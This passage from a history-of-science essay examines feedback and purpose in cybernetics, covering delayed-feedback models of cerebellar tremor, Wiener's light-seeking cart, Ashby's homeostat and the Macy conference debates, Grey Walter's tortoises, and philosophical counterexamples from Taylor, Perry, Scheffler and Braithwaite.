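| *k* = 1.2, delayed | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |
| *k* = 1.2, no delay | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gentle correction shrinks the error smoothly. With the strong one, the hand has passed the right place by step 2, but the brain is still responding to the old error of 1 and pushes the hand a further 1.2 in the same direction. This is how, in the 1943 paper's terms, badly damped feedback can become positive: a correction that arrives late enough adds to the error.

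To find where the trouble starts, try a solution of the form *x*(*n*) = *r*ⁿ. The rule becomes *r*² − *r* + *k* = 0, which gives

*r* = ½ × (1 ± √(1 − 4*k*))

Up to *k* = ¼, both values of *r* are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error can die away without swinging. Above ¼, the number under the root is negative and the hand swings from side to side. Each step multiplies the size of the swings by √*k*, so they shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Without the delay, the hand would remain stable up to *k* = 2, which is why the ship in the earlier example went out of control only when the correction was more than twice the error.

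A longer delay lowers the limit further. If the information is two steps old, the swings grow whenever *k* is above about 0.62. A *k* of 0.8, which is stable with one step of delay, therefore produces growing swings with two, so a patient could develop a tremor without correcting any harder than before.

The equation leaves out one feature of the illness. In the equation, the swings grow with time, wherever the hand is. But according to *Is MS Intention Tremor Amplitude Related to Changed Peripheral Reflexes?*, doctors define intention tremor, the usual modern name for the illness, by its growth towards the end of a visually guided movement. One likely reason the tremor grows there is that people need more visual correction as they approach the target, and vision is slow.

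### The moth and the bedbug

Wiener wanted a machine that would show both purpose tremor and the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which behaves in nearly the opposite way. Parkinson's tremor is worst at rest and often eases when the patient does something, and some surgeons in the early stages of the disease still operate successfully. Wiener explained the difference by proposing that lifting a glass takes two kinds of feedback. "Voluntary" feedback guides the hand to the mouth, while "postural" feedback keeps the other joints at the right tension. He thought purpose tremor was a fault in the voluntary feedback and Parkinson's tremor a fault in the postural feedback.

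Henry Singleton, an engineer at MIT, built the machine. Wiener describes it as a small cart with a motor on the rear axle and a single front wheel for steering. Two photoelectric cells faced forward, one covering the left and the other the right. A circuit compared their signals and set a target position for the steering. A second circuit measured how far the steering was from that position and drove a motor to close the gap. Wiener called the cart the Moth when it steered towards the brighter side and the Bedbug when it steered away.

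Like the Mark 24 torpedo, the cart had one feedback loop that ran through its surroundings and another inside its steering gear. Each loop had an adjustable amplifier. When the first amplifier was turned up too far, the cart approached the light in wider and wider swings, like the cerebellar patient's hand. When the second was turned up too far, the steering trembled in the dark. Wiener explained that a signal from the light opposes the inner feedback and so weakens it, as a patient's deliberate movement calms the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The US Army Medical Corps photographed the cart alongside real cases of tremor to help train its neurologists.

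The cart was a good teaching aid but weak evidence. Wiener wrote that its purpose was to "act according to our theories", so it could show that two overdriven feedbacks produce two tremors, but not that the brain works this way. Loeb's conclusions from the electric dog went too far for the same reason.

Wiener also came close to equating goal-seeking with voluntary action when he described the cart. He called its response to light the analogue of a voluntary feedback because, in humans, "a voluntary action is essentially a choice among tropisms". The cart had two tropisms, towards light and away from it, but Wiener describes nothing in it that chose between them, so presumably the person who set the circuit did. He also called it a machine with a "simple fixed built-in purpose", yet wrote that in the dark it "is not given a purpose". But a built-in purpose would still be there in the dark,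 when the cart lacked only a target.

### The cerebellum as a predictor

In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. Wiener later wrote that it could "be shown mathematically" that this feedback is "excessively large" in both kinds of tremor. Researchers have since measured the feedback in cerebellar patients.

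Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, compared eleven patients with eleven healthy people of similar age. Each sat with one arm in a robotic frame that let only the elbow move. A screen hid the arm, and a white dot showed the position of the fingertip. Participants had to keep the dot on a moving green target. The target's motion combined fifteen rhythms, from one swing every ten seconds to more than two a second, so it was very hard to anticipate. From the size and timing of the response to each rhythm, the researchers could estimate separately how strongly people corrected their errors and how long they took to do so.

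The patients corrected as strongly as the healthy people but lagged much further behind. The model that best explained this included a Smith predictor for the healthy people but not for the patients. A Smith predictor is a control system that uses the commands it has already sent to estimate where the limb should be now. It then bases its corrections on this estimate instead of on outdated sensory information. In the equation above, a perfect predictor would calculate *x*(*n*) from *x*(*n*−1) and its last correction, and so turn the second row of the table into the third. It could not predict a jolt to the elbow, so it would still need feedback.

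If delay causes the trouble, compensating for it should help. In a further experiment, Zimmet and colleagues had twelve patients reach for a fixed target while the computer used the arm's acceleration to shift the dot ahead of the hand. The patients overshot and undershot less. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between a patient and a machine, because the researchers changed the feedback and the movement improved.

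Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, let people move the whole arm in virtual reality. Ataxia is a loss of coordination, here caused by damage to the cerebellum. The target moved unpredictably, and the computer also jittered the dot representing the hand, so the researchers could separate feedback (the response to a visible error) from feedforward control (the response to the target's own movement).

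| | 17 people with ataxia | 18 people without |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in feedback | 144 ms | 123 ms |
| Strength of feedback | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Delay in feedforward control | 245 ms | 185 ms |

Here the patients' feedback was weaker than normal. When Cao and colleagues simulated the patients with normal-strength feedback, tracking became slightly worse. They suggest the weak feedback may be an adaptation that keeps the longer delay from causing instability, as a smaller *k* does in the equation.

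Neither study supports the idea that these patients simply over-correct. The 1943 phrase "inadequately damped" fits the evidence better than Wiener's "excessively large", though his phrase is defensible if it means too large for the delay. Research on speech also gives him some support. *Modeling framework disentangles cerebellar mechanisms in speech feedback control* concludes that people with cerebellar degeneration predict less reliably and therefore give more weight to what they hear, so they over-correct when an experimenter alters the sound of their voice.

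Most researchers now attribute cerebellar symptoms to faulty internal models, which the brain uses to predict what its commands will do. *Clinical and cognitive assessment in Friedreich ataxia clinical trials* calls this the leading explanation. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* disputes it, arguing that the same symptoms could come from a failure to coordinate events in time, without any simulation of the future. The longer delays that Cao and colleagues measured are compatible with either view.

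Some cerebellar tremor may not come from delayed feedback. Kakei, Manto and colleagues (2021), in *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor*, propose two kinds, one due to faulty prediction and the other to rhythmic activity in the inferior olive, a cluster of cells in the brain stem. But *Is MS Intention Tremor Amplitude Related to Changed Peripheral Reflexes?* notes that adding a weight to the limb changes both the size and the speed of cerebellar tremor. This suggests that signals from the limb contribute to it, since a rhythm that arose only in the brain would be less likely to change speed.

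The 1943 account of voluntary movement therefore holds, with a modification. Feedback guides the hand, mostly without our attention, and cerebellar damage disturbs this control. But a healthy person must also allow for the delay in her own nerves, even when neither the glass nor her mouth is a moving target. The 1943 classification defined prediction as foreseeing the path of a target or a missile. The moth had no predictor, so it was a better model of a patient with cerebellar damage than of a healthy person.

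The patient is also a problem for the view that voluntary purpose is nothing more than successful feedback control. Her feedback has failed, and in the words of the 1943 paper "the purpose will not be fulfilled", but she still has the purpose. She has decided to drink and can say so, whereas when Singleton's cart swung past the lamp, only its builders could say what it was supposed to do.

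## Ashby's homeostat

A Mark 24 torpedo with its hydrophone wires swapped would have steered away from submarines for the rest of its run. The homeostat, a machine that the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed in March 1948, could recover from this kind of mistake because it could change its own connections. When they made it unstable, it kept changing them until it reached a stable set.

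Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. Malapi-Nelson relates that he built the homeostat in his free time from spare Royal Air Force bomb-control gear, and named it with Walter Cannon's work on homeostasis in mind. He wanted to explain how a brain's behaviour changes for the better. His standard example in *Design for a Brain* (1952) was a kitten. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or stalk it, but later it settles at a distance where it is neither too hot nor too cold. Di Paolo (2006) writes in *A framework for adaptive behaviour* that Ashby viewed the organism as a purposeless machine, so he had to explain purposeful behaviour rather than assume it.

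### Four needles and four switches

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that moved like the needle of a dial. The further a magnet turned from its central position, the more current its unit sent out. This current ran through coils around all four magnets, including the unit's own, and pushed the magnets to one side or the other.

Let *x*₁ to *x*₄ be the angles of the four needles from the centre. In a simplified form of Ashby's equation, which Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, gives,

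rate of change of *x*₁ = *a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄

and the other three needles have equations of the same kind. The number *a*₁₂ is the strength of the link from unit 2 to unit 1. If it is positive, needle 2 pushes needle 1 to the same side as itself, and if it is negative, to the opposite side. The sixteen link strengths together do the job of the torpedo's steering rule.

An operator could set the links by hand or leave them to a uniselector, a rotary switch that moves one step at a time. Each unit had a uniselector with 25 positions, and each position gave different values to the links coming into that unit. The four switches together allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 settings. When a needle swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch stepped every two or three seconds until the needle came back. Without the pause between steps, the switch might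 have passed over a good setting before the needle had moved.

The search was random only in the sense that the link values were in no useful order. Ashby took them from a published table of random numbers and wired them in permanently, so the angles of the needles and the positions of the switches determined what the machine did next.

A single unit linked only to itself shows how the search works. The needle's deflection, *x*, changes at a rate of *ax*. Suppose someone pushes the needle 10 degrees to one side. If *a* is −0.5 per second, the needle is back to about 2 degrees after three seconds. If *a* is +0.5, it reaches 45 degrees in the same time, and the switch keeps changing *a* until it reaches a negative value.

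### A run with three units

In one run that Ashby recorded, three units formed a ring in which unit 1 pushed unit 2, 2 pushed 3, and 3 pushed 1. The link from 3 to 1 was permanent, and the operator controlled the link from 2 to 3. Only the link from 1 to 2 went through a uniselector.

The ring was stable at first. The operator pushed needle 1 down, needle 2 followed it, needle 3 followed needle 2, and needle 3 forced needle 1 back up. The operator then reversed the link from 2 to 3. Now a downward movement of needle 1 sent needle 3 up, and needle 3 sent needle 1 further down. The movement grew until it set off the switch, which stepped through its positions until the ring was stable again. When the operator pushed needle 1 again, needle 2 moved the opposite way.

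| | Link 1 to 2 (switch) | Link 2 to 3 (operator) | Link 3 to 1 (permanent) | Effect on a push to needle 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | same way | same way | opposite way | opposes it |
| After the operator's reversal | same way | opposite way | opposite way | adds to it |
| After the search | opposite way | opposite way | opposite way | opposes it |

An odd number of reversals around the ring opposes a disturbance, and an even number adds to it. The operator had added one reversal, and the switch cancelled its effect by adding another. How long such a search took depended on chance. In a run with a single unit, after one reversal the first new position held, but after the next reversal three positions failed before the fourth held.

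Ashby also tested the machine with faults he had not thought of when he built it. In one test he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made a stable set of three units unstable, and the switches changed the links until the units were stable with the fibre in place. Nobody had worked out the new links beforehand. They depended on the fibre, so the units became unstable again when the operator removed it.

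### What Ashby supplied and what the machine found

Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. An ordinary stable system, such as the ship's steering gear, corrects disturbances with the connections it has. An ultrastable system also discards connections that carry it to a limit and keeps the first ones that do not. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to an aircraft's ailerons the wrong way round. The automatic pilot would respond to a small roll by increasing it, and would persist "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake at first, but the growing roll would trigger its switches, and it would level the aircraft once they reached a suitable position.

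An *essential variable* is a quantity that must stay within limits for an organism to survive, such as body temperature. In the homeostat, the needle angles represented essential variables. An animal has to change its behaviour before such a variable reaches the lethal limit, so it needs an earlier signal, such as pain. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl born without a sense of pain. Several times when she was small, her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Ashby wrote that an ultrastable system, too, "may seek an inappropriate goal" if the signals come at the wrong point.

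Ashby gave the homeostat its limits, its search procedure, including the pause, and the 25 sets of values on each switch. The machine found which of these values to keep. It could not make a link that he had not wired in, but he did not have to foresee the fault or choose a fix for it.

The homeostat gives an observer a reason to distinguish a machine's goal from its steering rule, which are hard to tell apart in the Mark 24. When the operator reversed a link in the homeostat, he changed its steering rule, and the switch then changed the rule again, but the limits the machine maintained stayed the same.

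The machine only keeps its needles within limits. A setting that leaves a needle swinging steadily between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right will persist, because the needle never closes the relay. Ashby knew that such settings could persist, but argued that small everyday disturbances would tend to eliminate them, since a needle that swings near its limit needs only a slight push to cross it.

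Battle met the problem in a wheeled robot based on Ashby's suggestion of a mobile homeostat that would seek bright places. Two homeostat units, simulated in software, controlled the motors, and the level of light was an essential variable. When the light fell too low, the robot changed its links at random. Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted a minute. Many of the stable settings made the robot spin on the spot, which kept the light level constant. In a more interesting one, it circled the lamp backwards about once every seven seconds. The robot did not seek the light in either case, because it only had to avoid the dark.

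### How long the search takes

The homeostat had four units, and Ashby estimated that a human brain has ten thousand million nerve cells. To find out whether the method would work in larger machines, he imagined a system of *N* = 1,000 parts, each with a chance *p* = ½ of becoming stable in any second. He compared three ways the whole system might succeed.

| How the parts succeed | Average time | Ashby's figure | What the formula gives |
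|---|---|---|---|
| all in the same second | (1/*p*)ᴺ seconds | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | the same |
| one after another, each keeping its success | *N*/*p* seconds | about 8 minutes | about 33 minutes |
| each separately, all searching at once | roughly 1/*p* seconds | about half a second | about 2 seconds |

The second and third of Ashby's figures are slips, apparently because he multiplied by *p* where his formulas divide by it. The two-second figure is the average for a single part, and the slowest of a thousand would take about 11 seconds. Neither point affects his argument, which depends on the gap between the first row and the other two.

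How long a search takes depends on whether the system can keep a partial success. Ashby illustrated this with a person watching passing cars for number plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If ten cars in a row must show the digits in order, the wait is about ten thousand million cars. If the watcher can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, the wait is about a hundred cars (Ashby wrote fifty).

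The homeostat is closer to the first case, because every unit acts on every other and a new link in one can upset the rest. A brain-sized homeostat would therefore almost never find a stable setting. If people had to acquire all their adult adaptation all at once, Ashby wrote, "we would wait for ever". Cutting the machine into independent parts makes the search fast, but the parts then cannot coordinate. He concluded that a large system needs parts that can separate for a time and then rejoin.

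Malapi-Nelson describes Ashby's attempt to build such a machine, the Dispersive And Multi-stable System (DAMS). Its neon tubes passed current only above a certain threshold, so a part that had settled could drop out of the circuit while the others went on searching. The design became so complicated that Ashby decided to join the components at random and trust his theory. By the time DAMS had ten valves, he found it "exceedingly difficult to understand". He watched it for two years, and it never became stable. One failed machine does not refute the theory, but it leaves the homeostat as only a small-scale demonstration.

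### The 1952 Macy conference

Ashby presented the homeostat in New York on March 20, 1952, at one of the Macy Foundation's conferences on cybernetics. His most persistent critic was Julian Bigelow, who had helped write the 1943 paper. Ashby said that the environment often consists of parts that are separable for a time, though not permanently, and his hopes for larger machines depended on this. Bigelow objected that the real environment was mostly not like that. Neither man could settle the point in general, since it varies from task to task. Ashby gave driving as an example of a skill whose parts are hard to separate at first. A learner who tries to change gear also swerves, and only later can he change gear without disturbing his steering.

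The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that an ant looking for sugar searches in the way the homeostat does. Ashby answered that some random trial is necessary in difficult situations, and that he knew of no other way for an organism to find a favourable condition. This claim was too strong, because an animal can also search systematically. According to Ashby's diary, Bigelow insisted that random search had no advantage over systematic search. The homeostat offers little support for Ashby's claim, since each of its switches moved through its positions one step at a time. Ashby himself objected when the engineer Jerome Wiesner called the machine "randomly operated".

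The longest argument was about learning. In the transcript Malapi-Nelson quotes, Bigelow granted that the machine found a solution but asked why that implied it had learned anything. He said that if you keep banging a box with a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom, the ball will eventually fall through, and by Ashby's standard the box has learned. The logician Walter Pitts thought the homeostat "a bit better than that". He was right, for two reasons he did not give. The homeostat drives its own search, without anyone having to shake it. It also keeps correcting disturbances after it finds a solution, and searches again if its links fail, whereas the box does nothing more once the ball is out.

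The zoologist J. Z. Young proposed testing for learning by whether a system's properties had changed afterwards, and he thought the homeostat showed no such change. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. Bigelow said yes. "Well, the homeostat behaves differently," Ashby replied. He was holding Bigelow to the method of the 1943 paper, which was to judge objects by their inputs and outputs. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) later made this the defining feature of cybernetics, in which one asks of a machine "what does it do?" rather than what it is.

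The remarks Malapi-Nelson quotes do not fully support his view that this reply won the audience over. Pitts called the homeostat a learning device. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, called it one in the same sense as Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse, which could learn one maze. Bigelow had agreed that the mouse learned, but in these exchanges he never agreed that the homeostat did. Hutchinson accepted only that its learning resembled that of an ecological system.

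One can accept Ashby's rule of judging by behaviour and still object that the homeostat never improved with practice as a rat does. Ashby described a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. At first it jumped, squealed and bit the bars until it happened to press the pedal, but after ten trials it usually went straight there. Ashby conceded that if the homeostat adapted to one situation, then to another, and then met the first again, it usually had to start from scratch, with no tendency to adapt faster than before.

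If two situations alternated, the homeostat could eventually find a single setting that suited both, and Ashby recorded a run in which it did. But he calculated that if each setting had a one in ten chance of suiting any one situation, and finding a setting for one situation took a second on average, finding one that suited all of twenty situations would take 3,200 million centuries.

The homeostat learned in the sense that its behaviour changed after a failure and became more suitable. It did not retain earlier solutions, whereas a child who learns two times three still remembers two times two. It is also accurate to say that the homeostat fell into a stable state, provided one adds that it changed which states were stable for it. Philosophers separately took up the question of whether a stable state should be called a goal.

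### Grey Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built his first two mechanical tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, at about the same time. According to IEEE Spectrum, each had three wheels, separate motors for driving and steering, and a "brain" of two valves. A photocell on the neck turned with the steering and scanned the room for light. A contact sensor made the tortoise turn away when its shell hit something. The Computer History Museum's *Grey Walter with Elsie* describes how Elsie sought moderate light and avoided both strong light and darkness.

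In 1950 Walter fixed candles to the tortoises' shells and recorded their paths as streaks of light in long-exposure photographs. One, which the University of the West of England reproduces, shows Elsie approaching a lamp and then circling it at a distance. Elsie's rules would produce roughly this path, though it might look like wary curiosity, because they turned the robot away where the light was too strong and brought it back where the light was too weak.

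Walter encouraged people to see his tortoises as lifelike. *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*, in Nautilus, quotes him as writing that a tortoise explores "actively, persistently, systematically as most animals do", and in *Scientific American* he suggested that the tortoises showed free will. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* attributes the same behaviour to "simple tropisms", which makes Elsie comparable to the electric dog. Walter gave his machines mock Latin names, and he called Ashby's homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine. The name fits because the homeostat's needles stay at rest until someone disturbs it.

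The tortoise looked far more purposeful than the homeostat. It moved about, approached things that a spectator could see, and went into its hutch when its battery ran low. People usually recognise purpose in animals by these signs, but a fixed steering rule can produce them all. The homeostat's more unusual ability, changing its own connections, shows only after someone has disturbed it, and then only as a few needles that swing out and come back. To detect the change, an observer must push a needle before and after the search and compare which way the others move.

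The homeostat is more purposeful than Elsie in some respects, but Elsie better fits the 1943 definition of a goal, which requires an object outside the machine. Elsie's lamp is such an object, while the homeostat's needles only have to stay within their own limits. The homeostat's search has no practical use until the machine is connected to something outside it, such as the ailerons in Ashby's example.

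## Philosophers' counterexamples, 1950–1971

At the Macy conference, Bigelow and Ashby argued about whether a machine that settles into a stable state has learned anything. Philosophers asked whether such a machine has a goal at all. Their debate began in 1950, when Richard Taylor of Brown University attacked the 1943 paper in *Philosophy of Science*. The same issue included a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and Taylor's rejoinder.

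In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) said he was answering a seven-year-old essay because it had gained an importance "not wholly apparent" when it came out. He attributed this to Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which had since found a large audience and presented the essay as the programme for a whole body of experiments.

### Clocks, wheels and cables

Taylor took the 1943 definitions literally and looked for unintended cases that fit them. He noted that if any change in an object's relation to its surroundings counts as behaviour, then a still object behaves whenever the things around it move, as a lighthouse would when a ship sailed past. This does little harm, because the 1943 classification then sets aside anything that does not supply its own energy.

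Taylor's attack on the definition of a goal was more serious. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, describes two of his examples. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January has reached a final condition with a definite relation in time to another event, the start of the year, so it would seem to qualify as purposeful. A weighted roulette wheel would also qualify, because it would have a definite place to stop. Taylor also complained that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had not defined the "correlation" that an object must reach with its goal. He took them to mean only that the two stand in some relation to each other.

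The clock is easy to dismiss because it stopped at midnight by coincidence. If someone repairs it and sets it going again, it will run past the next midnight. The wheel is harder to dismiss. If it stands upright, the weight ends up at the bottom however hard anyone spins it, and if someone pushes it to one side, it swings back. So it reaches the same condition from many starting points and returns there after every disturbance. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude it only because its energy comes from gravity and from the person who spins it.

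In Taylor's best-known example, as Malapi-Nelson retells it, a ship pulls in a torpedo by a wire or rope attached to its nose. The torpedo reaches the ship, and if something knocks it off its path, the line pulls it back. The 1943 classification also rules out this example, because the ship does the pulling and the torpedo's behaviour is therefore passive.

This answer fails if the winch is inside the torpedo, runs on the torpedo's own battery, and winds in a cable fixed to the ship. The behaviour is then active, and the torpedo still arrives wherever the ship goes. It even passes the test that separated the light-guided machine from the machine merely aimed at a lamp, because it turns when its goal moves. The winch, however, senses nothing. It winds at the same rate whether the ship is ahead or off to one side, so no part of it responds to an error, and Hazen would not have called it a servomechanism.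 But an observer could not learn this from the torpedo's path alone, and would have to notice the cable and look at the winch.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of a lifeless thing without implicitly referring to human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also makes a loud noise, destroys itself and comes to a stop. Why is the hit the goal rather than one of the other results?

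An experimenter can do more here than Taylor allowed. In trials in October 1944, the navy put a ship and a noisemaker in different places and saw which one the T5 followed. The philosopher Larry Wright later described a similar test on plankton that change their depth over the course of a day. He said that experiments with artificial lamps could show that the plankton's goal was a constant level of light, though Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that Wright did not have the biology quite right.

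However, constancy alone would pick out the wrong result. Any electric torpedo that runs for long enough ends with a flat battery, whether or not it finds a ship, so a flat battery is a more dependable outcome than a hit. But nothing in the torpedo works to flatten the battery. If a mechanic fitted a bigger one, the torpedo would not speed up to drain it in the same time, whereas it does turn when the sound moves. A goal should therefore be a result that the machine adjusts its movements to bring about. An observer can apply this standard without knowing what anybody wants. By this standard, the T5's goal is "the loudest sound". Taylor was right that "a ship" and "the enemy" come from the people who fired it.

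### The car and the pedestrian

Rosenblueth and Wiener began their reply by remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the 1943 paper. They then gave their own example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

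For the pursuit itself, it would make almost none, since either car would steer by negative feedback, as Ferrell's anti-aircraft gunner did.

But Rosenblueth and Wiener include the purpose in their description of the example, and the car's path does not establish it. A driver who wanted to return a dropped wallet, or only to frighten the man, would follow him in much the same way until the last few metres. They could fairly reply that braking is behaviour too. But if the man went into a shop, a driver who meant to kill him might wait outside, follow him on foot, or come back the next day, while a car with only equipment for following people would stop at the door or hit the shop window. These differences are all visible from outside, so they do not refute the behaviourist method. They do suggest that a wish to kill someone affects far more than steering, and that a machine which merely steers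 like a murderer does not share his purpose.

In a passage that Nahas quotes, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of whatever performs it. Nahas thinks they wanted a concept that scientists could use, and did not much care what purpose really is. This is a sensible aim for a laboratory, but it does not answer Taylor's objection. Okasha finds a mistake in a similar argument by Ernest Nagel, who confused what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. A doctor may recognise measles by its rash, yet measles is an infection, and a patient can have it before the rash appears. Similarly, people may recognise purposes by watching what others do, even if purpose is not itself a pattern of movement.

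Malapi-Nelson says that Rosenblueth and Wiener also dismissed some of Taylor's objections as merely verbal and others as not worth discussing. He thinks their strongest point was that Taylor relied on an outdated, Newtonian idea of causes. That judgment is hard to accept, because Taylor's clock, wheel and cable work as counterexamples whatever the right theory of causes is, and the 1943 paper had itself set causality aside.

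### Taylor's alternative

In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted the complaint that he had criticised their conception of purpose without giving his own. He now proposed that an act is purposeful if the agent desires something and believes that the act will help to bring it about, an idea he took from a 1926 paper by the philosopher C. J. Ducasse. The murderous driver meets this standard because he wants to hit the man and thinks that steering left will do it. However well the guided car steers, it has no purpose by Taylor's standard because it has no desires or beliefs. Malcolm, in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, later put explanations by desire and belief into a general form: whenever an organism has a goal and believes that it must behave in a certain way to reach it, it will behave in that way.

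This account explains why, as Taylor pointed out, people do not have to observe their own behaviour to know what they are trying to do. The 1943 definition does not explain this. If a purpose were a pattern in the car's movements, the driver would have to watch the road for a while before he could conclude that he was chasing somebody. The account also fits the patient with cerebellar damage, who still wants to drink when her hand can no longer bring the glass to her mouth.

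The difficulty is that Taylor used "belief" and "desire" very broadly. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If a belief need involve no thought, it is unclear why a T5 could not be said to have believed there was a ship where the noisemaker was. One answer is that the man's belief would affect many other things he did. He would offer the chair to a guest, and after the accident he would test the next one before sitting down. The T5's response to sound affected only its steering. This difference is real, but it is a difference in behaviour, so Rosenblueth and Wiener could have accepted it without giving up their method.

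Okasha reports a further objection from Nagel, that accounts like Taylor's, which Nagel called the "intentional view", do not account for goals in organisms that cannot form intentions, or in parts of organisms, such as the system that keeps the amount of water in the blood steady. Taylor could reply that people use "goal" more loosely in such cases, but that would leave unexplained the looser use, which interested the cyberneticians.

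*Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), a note in the same journal, suggested that the discussion had overlooked the psychological side of the problem. This was unfair to Taylor, who had discussed desires and beliefs, which are clearly psychological.

### What Perry had said in 1917

Taylor added that the thesis was not new. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had examined a nearly identical one in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

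According to Nahas, Perry compared several accounts of purpose then in circulation and found the same pattern in all of them, in which the environment changes, the organism responds, and the combined result stays constant. The response may maintain an existing balance, as in a thermostat, or establish a new one, as in a growing organism. Other responses come before the change they compensate for, much like the behaviour that Rosenblueth and colleagues later called predictive.

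One of those accounts came from Perry's colleague Edwin Holt, who in 1915 imagined a swimming creature with a light receptor on each side, each working the fin on the opposite side. The creature would swim towards the light, whereas with only one receptor and one fin it could only circle. Miessner's electric dog, which ran on wheels, had been doing the same since 1912. Wiener attended seminars by Holt and Perry at Harvard and corresponded with Perry afterwards, so he may well have known these ideas, though Nahas calls the evidence of influence limited and circumstantial.

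Perry doubted that such adjustments amounted to purpose. A thermostat's response offsets the change in temperature, but he saw no sense in adding that the response occurs *in order to* offset it. He thought purpose required learning. An animal that tries one action after another has what he called a higher propensity, which keeps it trying and determines what counts as success, and lower propensities, the particular actions it tries. An action becomes a means to an end when the animal adopts it because it works.

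The torpedo fails this standard because engineers chose its steering rule and it never tries another. The homeostat comes closer. Its limits define success, its switch positions are the trials, and it keeps a position because the needles stay within the limits. It falls short because it stores no record of what worked before. Taylor's reference to Perry is therefore more damaging than a charge of unoriginality, because Perry, a philosopher whom Wiener knew, had considered the feedback account of purpose a generation earlier and given a reason for thinking it too weak.

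### A cat at an empty mouse-hole

In 1959 the Harvard philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal object in his article *Thoughts on Teleology*. A cat may crouch at a mouse-hole to catch a mouse even when there is no mouse behind it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had written that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time" to direct behaviour, but in this case there is no mouse to send them.

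Perry had noticed the difficulty in 1918. He wrote that a person can hunt for a pin even when there is no pin, and that the person is not looking for any particular pin. In a comparison that Nahas quotes, Perry said the hunt is related to finding a pin as a lock is to a key that would fit it if the key existed.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that their sentence begins "If a goal is to be attained", so strictly it requires signals only when the behaviour succeeds, and the cat never catches anything. But this does not help the rest of their account, in which the margin of error controls the behaviour, because there is no distance between a cat and a nonexistent mouse. The hole cannot be the goal either, because the cat has already reached it and goes on waiting even though the error is zero.

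Suppose an aircrew mistakes a floating pipe for a periscope and drops a Mark 24 torpedo beside it, with no submarine for miles. The torpedo circles at its preset depth until the battery runs down. Its depth control keeps correcting errors, so on the 1943 account that depth is its goal. But it receives no signal from a submarine, so it is not seeking one. A torpedo that another crew drops near a real submarine is seeking one, although the two machines have the same parts, wiring and settings.

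The obvious repair is to say what the torpedo would do. If a submarine came within range and started its propellers, the torpedo would turn towards it. An experimenter could check this by lowering a noisemaker into the water. A torpedo with disconnected hydrophones would circle in the same way at first, but it would ignore the noisemaker. So the missing target is no reason to credit the torpedo with a thought of a submarine, but the definition must refer to signals the machine would respond to, whether or not it ever receives them.

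This repair produces too many goals. The circling torpedo would also turn towards a fishing boat or a British warship. Scheffler made the same point about the cat, which would drink a bowl of cream if someone put one in front of it, but is not waiting at the hole for cream. Everything the torpedo would pursue fits a single description, the loudest sound, but no such description works for the cat, because it likes both mice and cream and is waiting for only one of them. The natural explanation is that it expects a mouse to come out of the hole, which is close to Taylor's account of belief.

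Scheffler preferred to explain such behavior by its past effects. A baby first cries because it is uncomfortable, learns that crying brings its mother, and later cries in order to bring her, even when she has gone out. The baby cries now because crying worked before, so the absent mother does not have to send any signals. The cat may likewise have caught mice at holes before. The solution is attractive, and Scheffler agrees with Perry that learning is important, but it applies only to things that learn. It does not cover a Mark 24, which made a single attack and learned nothing on the way.

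### Braithwaite's plasticity

Other philosophers tried to improve the definition without bringing in beliefs or learning. Their shared test case was a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls to the bottom wherever it is put down, and rolls back if flicked, but hardly anybody thinks it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such things "the equilibrium problem".

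The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite based his account on *plasticity*, in a paper of 1946–47 and then in his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Start with a system in a particular state, *e*, and consider the different sets of circumstances, *f*, that it might meet from then on. Some of these would let it reach a given end, *G*. Braithwaite called the collection of them the variancy:

*V* = all the sets of circumstances *f* in which the system, starting from *e*, reaches *G*

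The behaviour is plastic with respect to *G* if *V* has more than one member, and the larger *V* is, the more plastic the behaviour.

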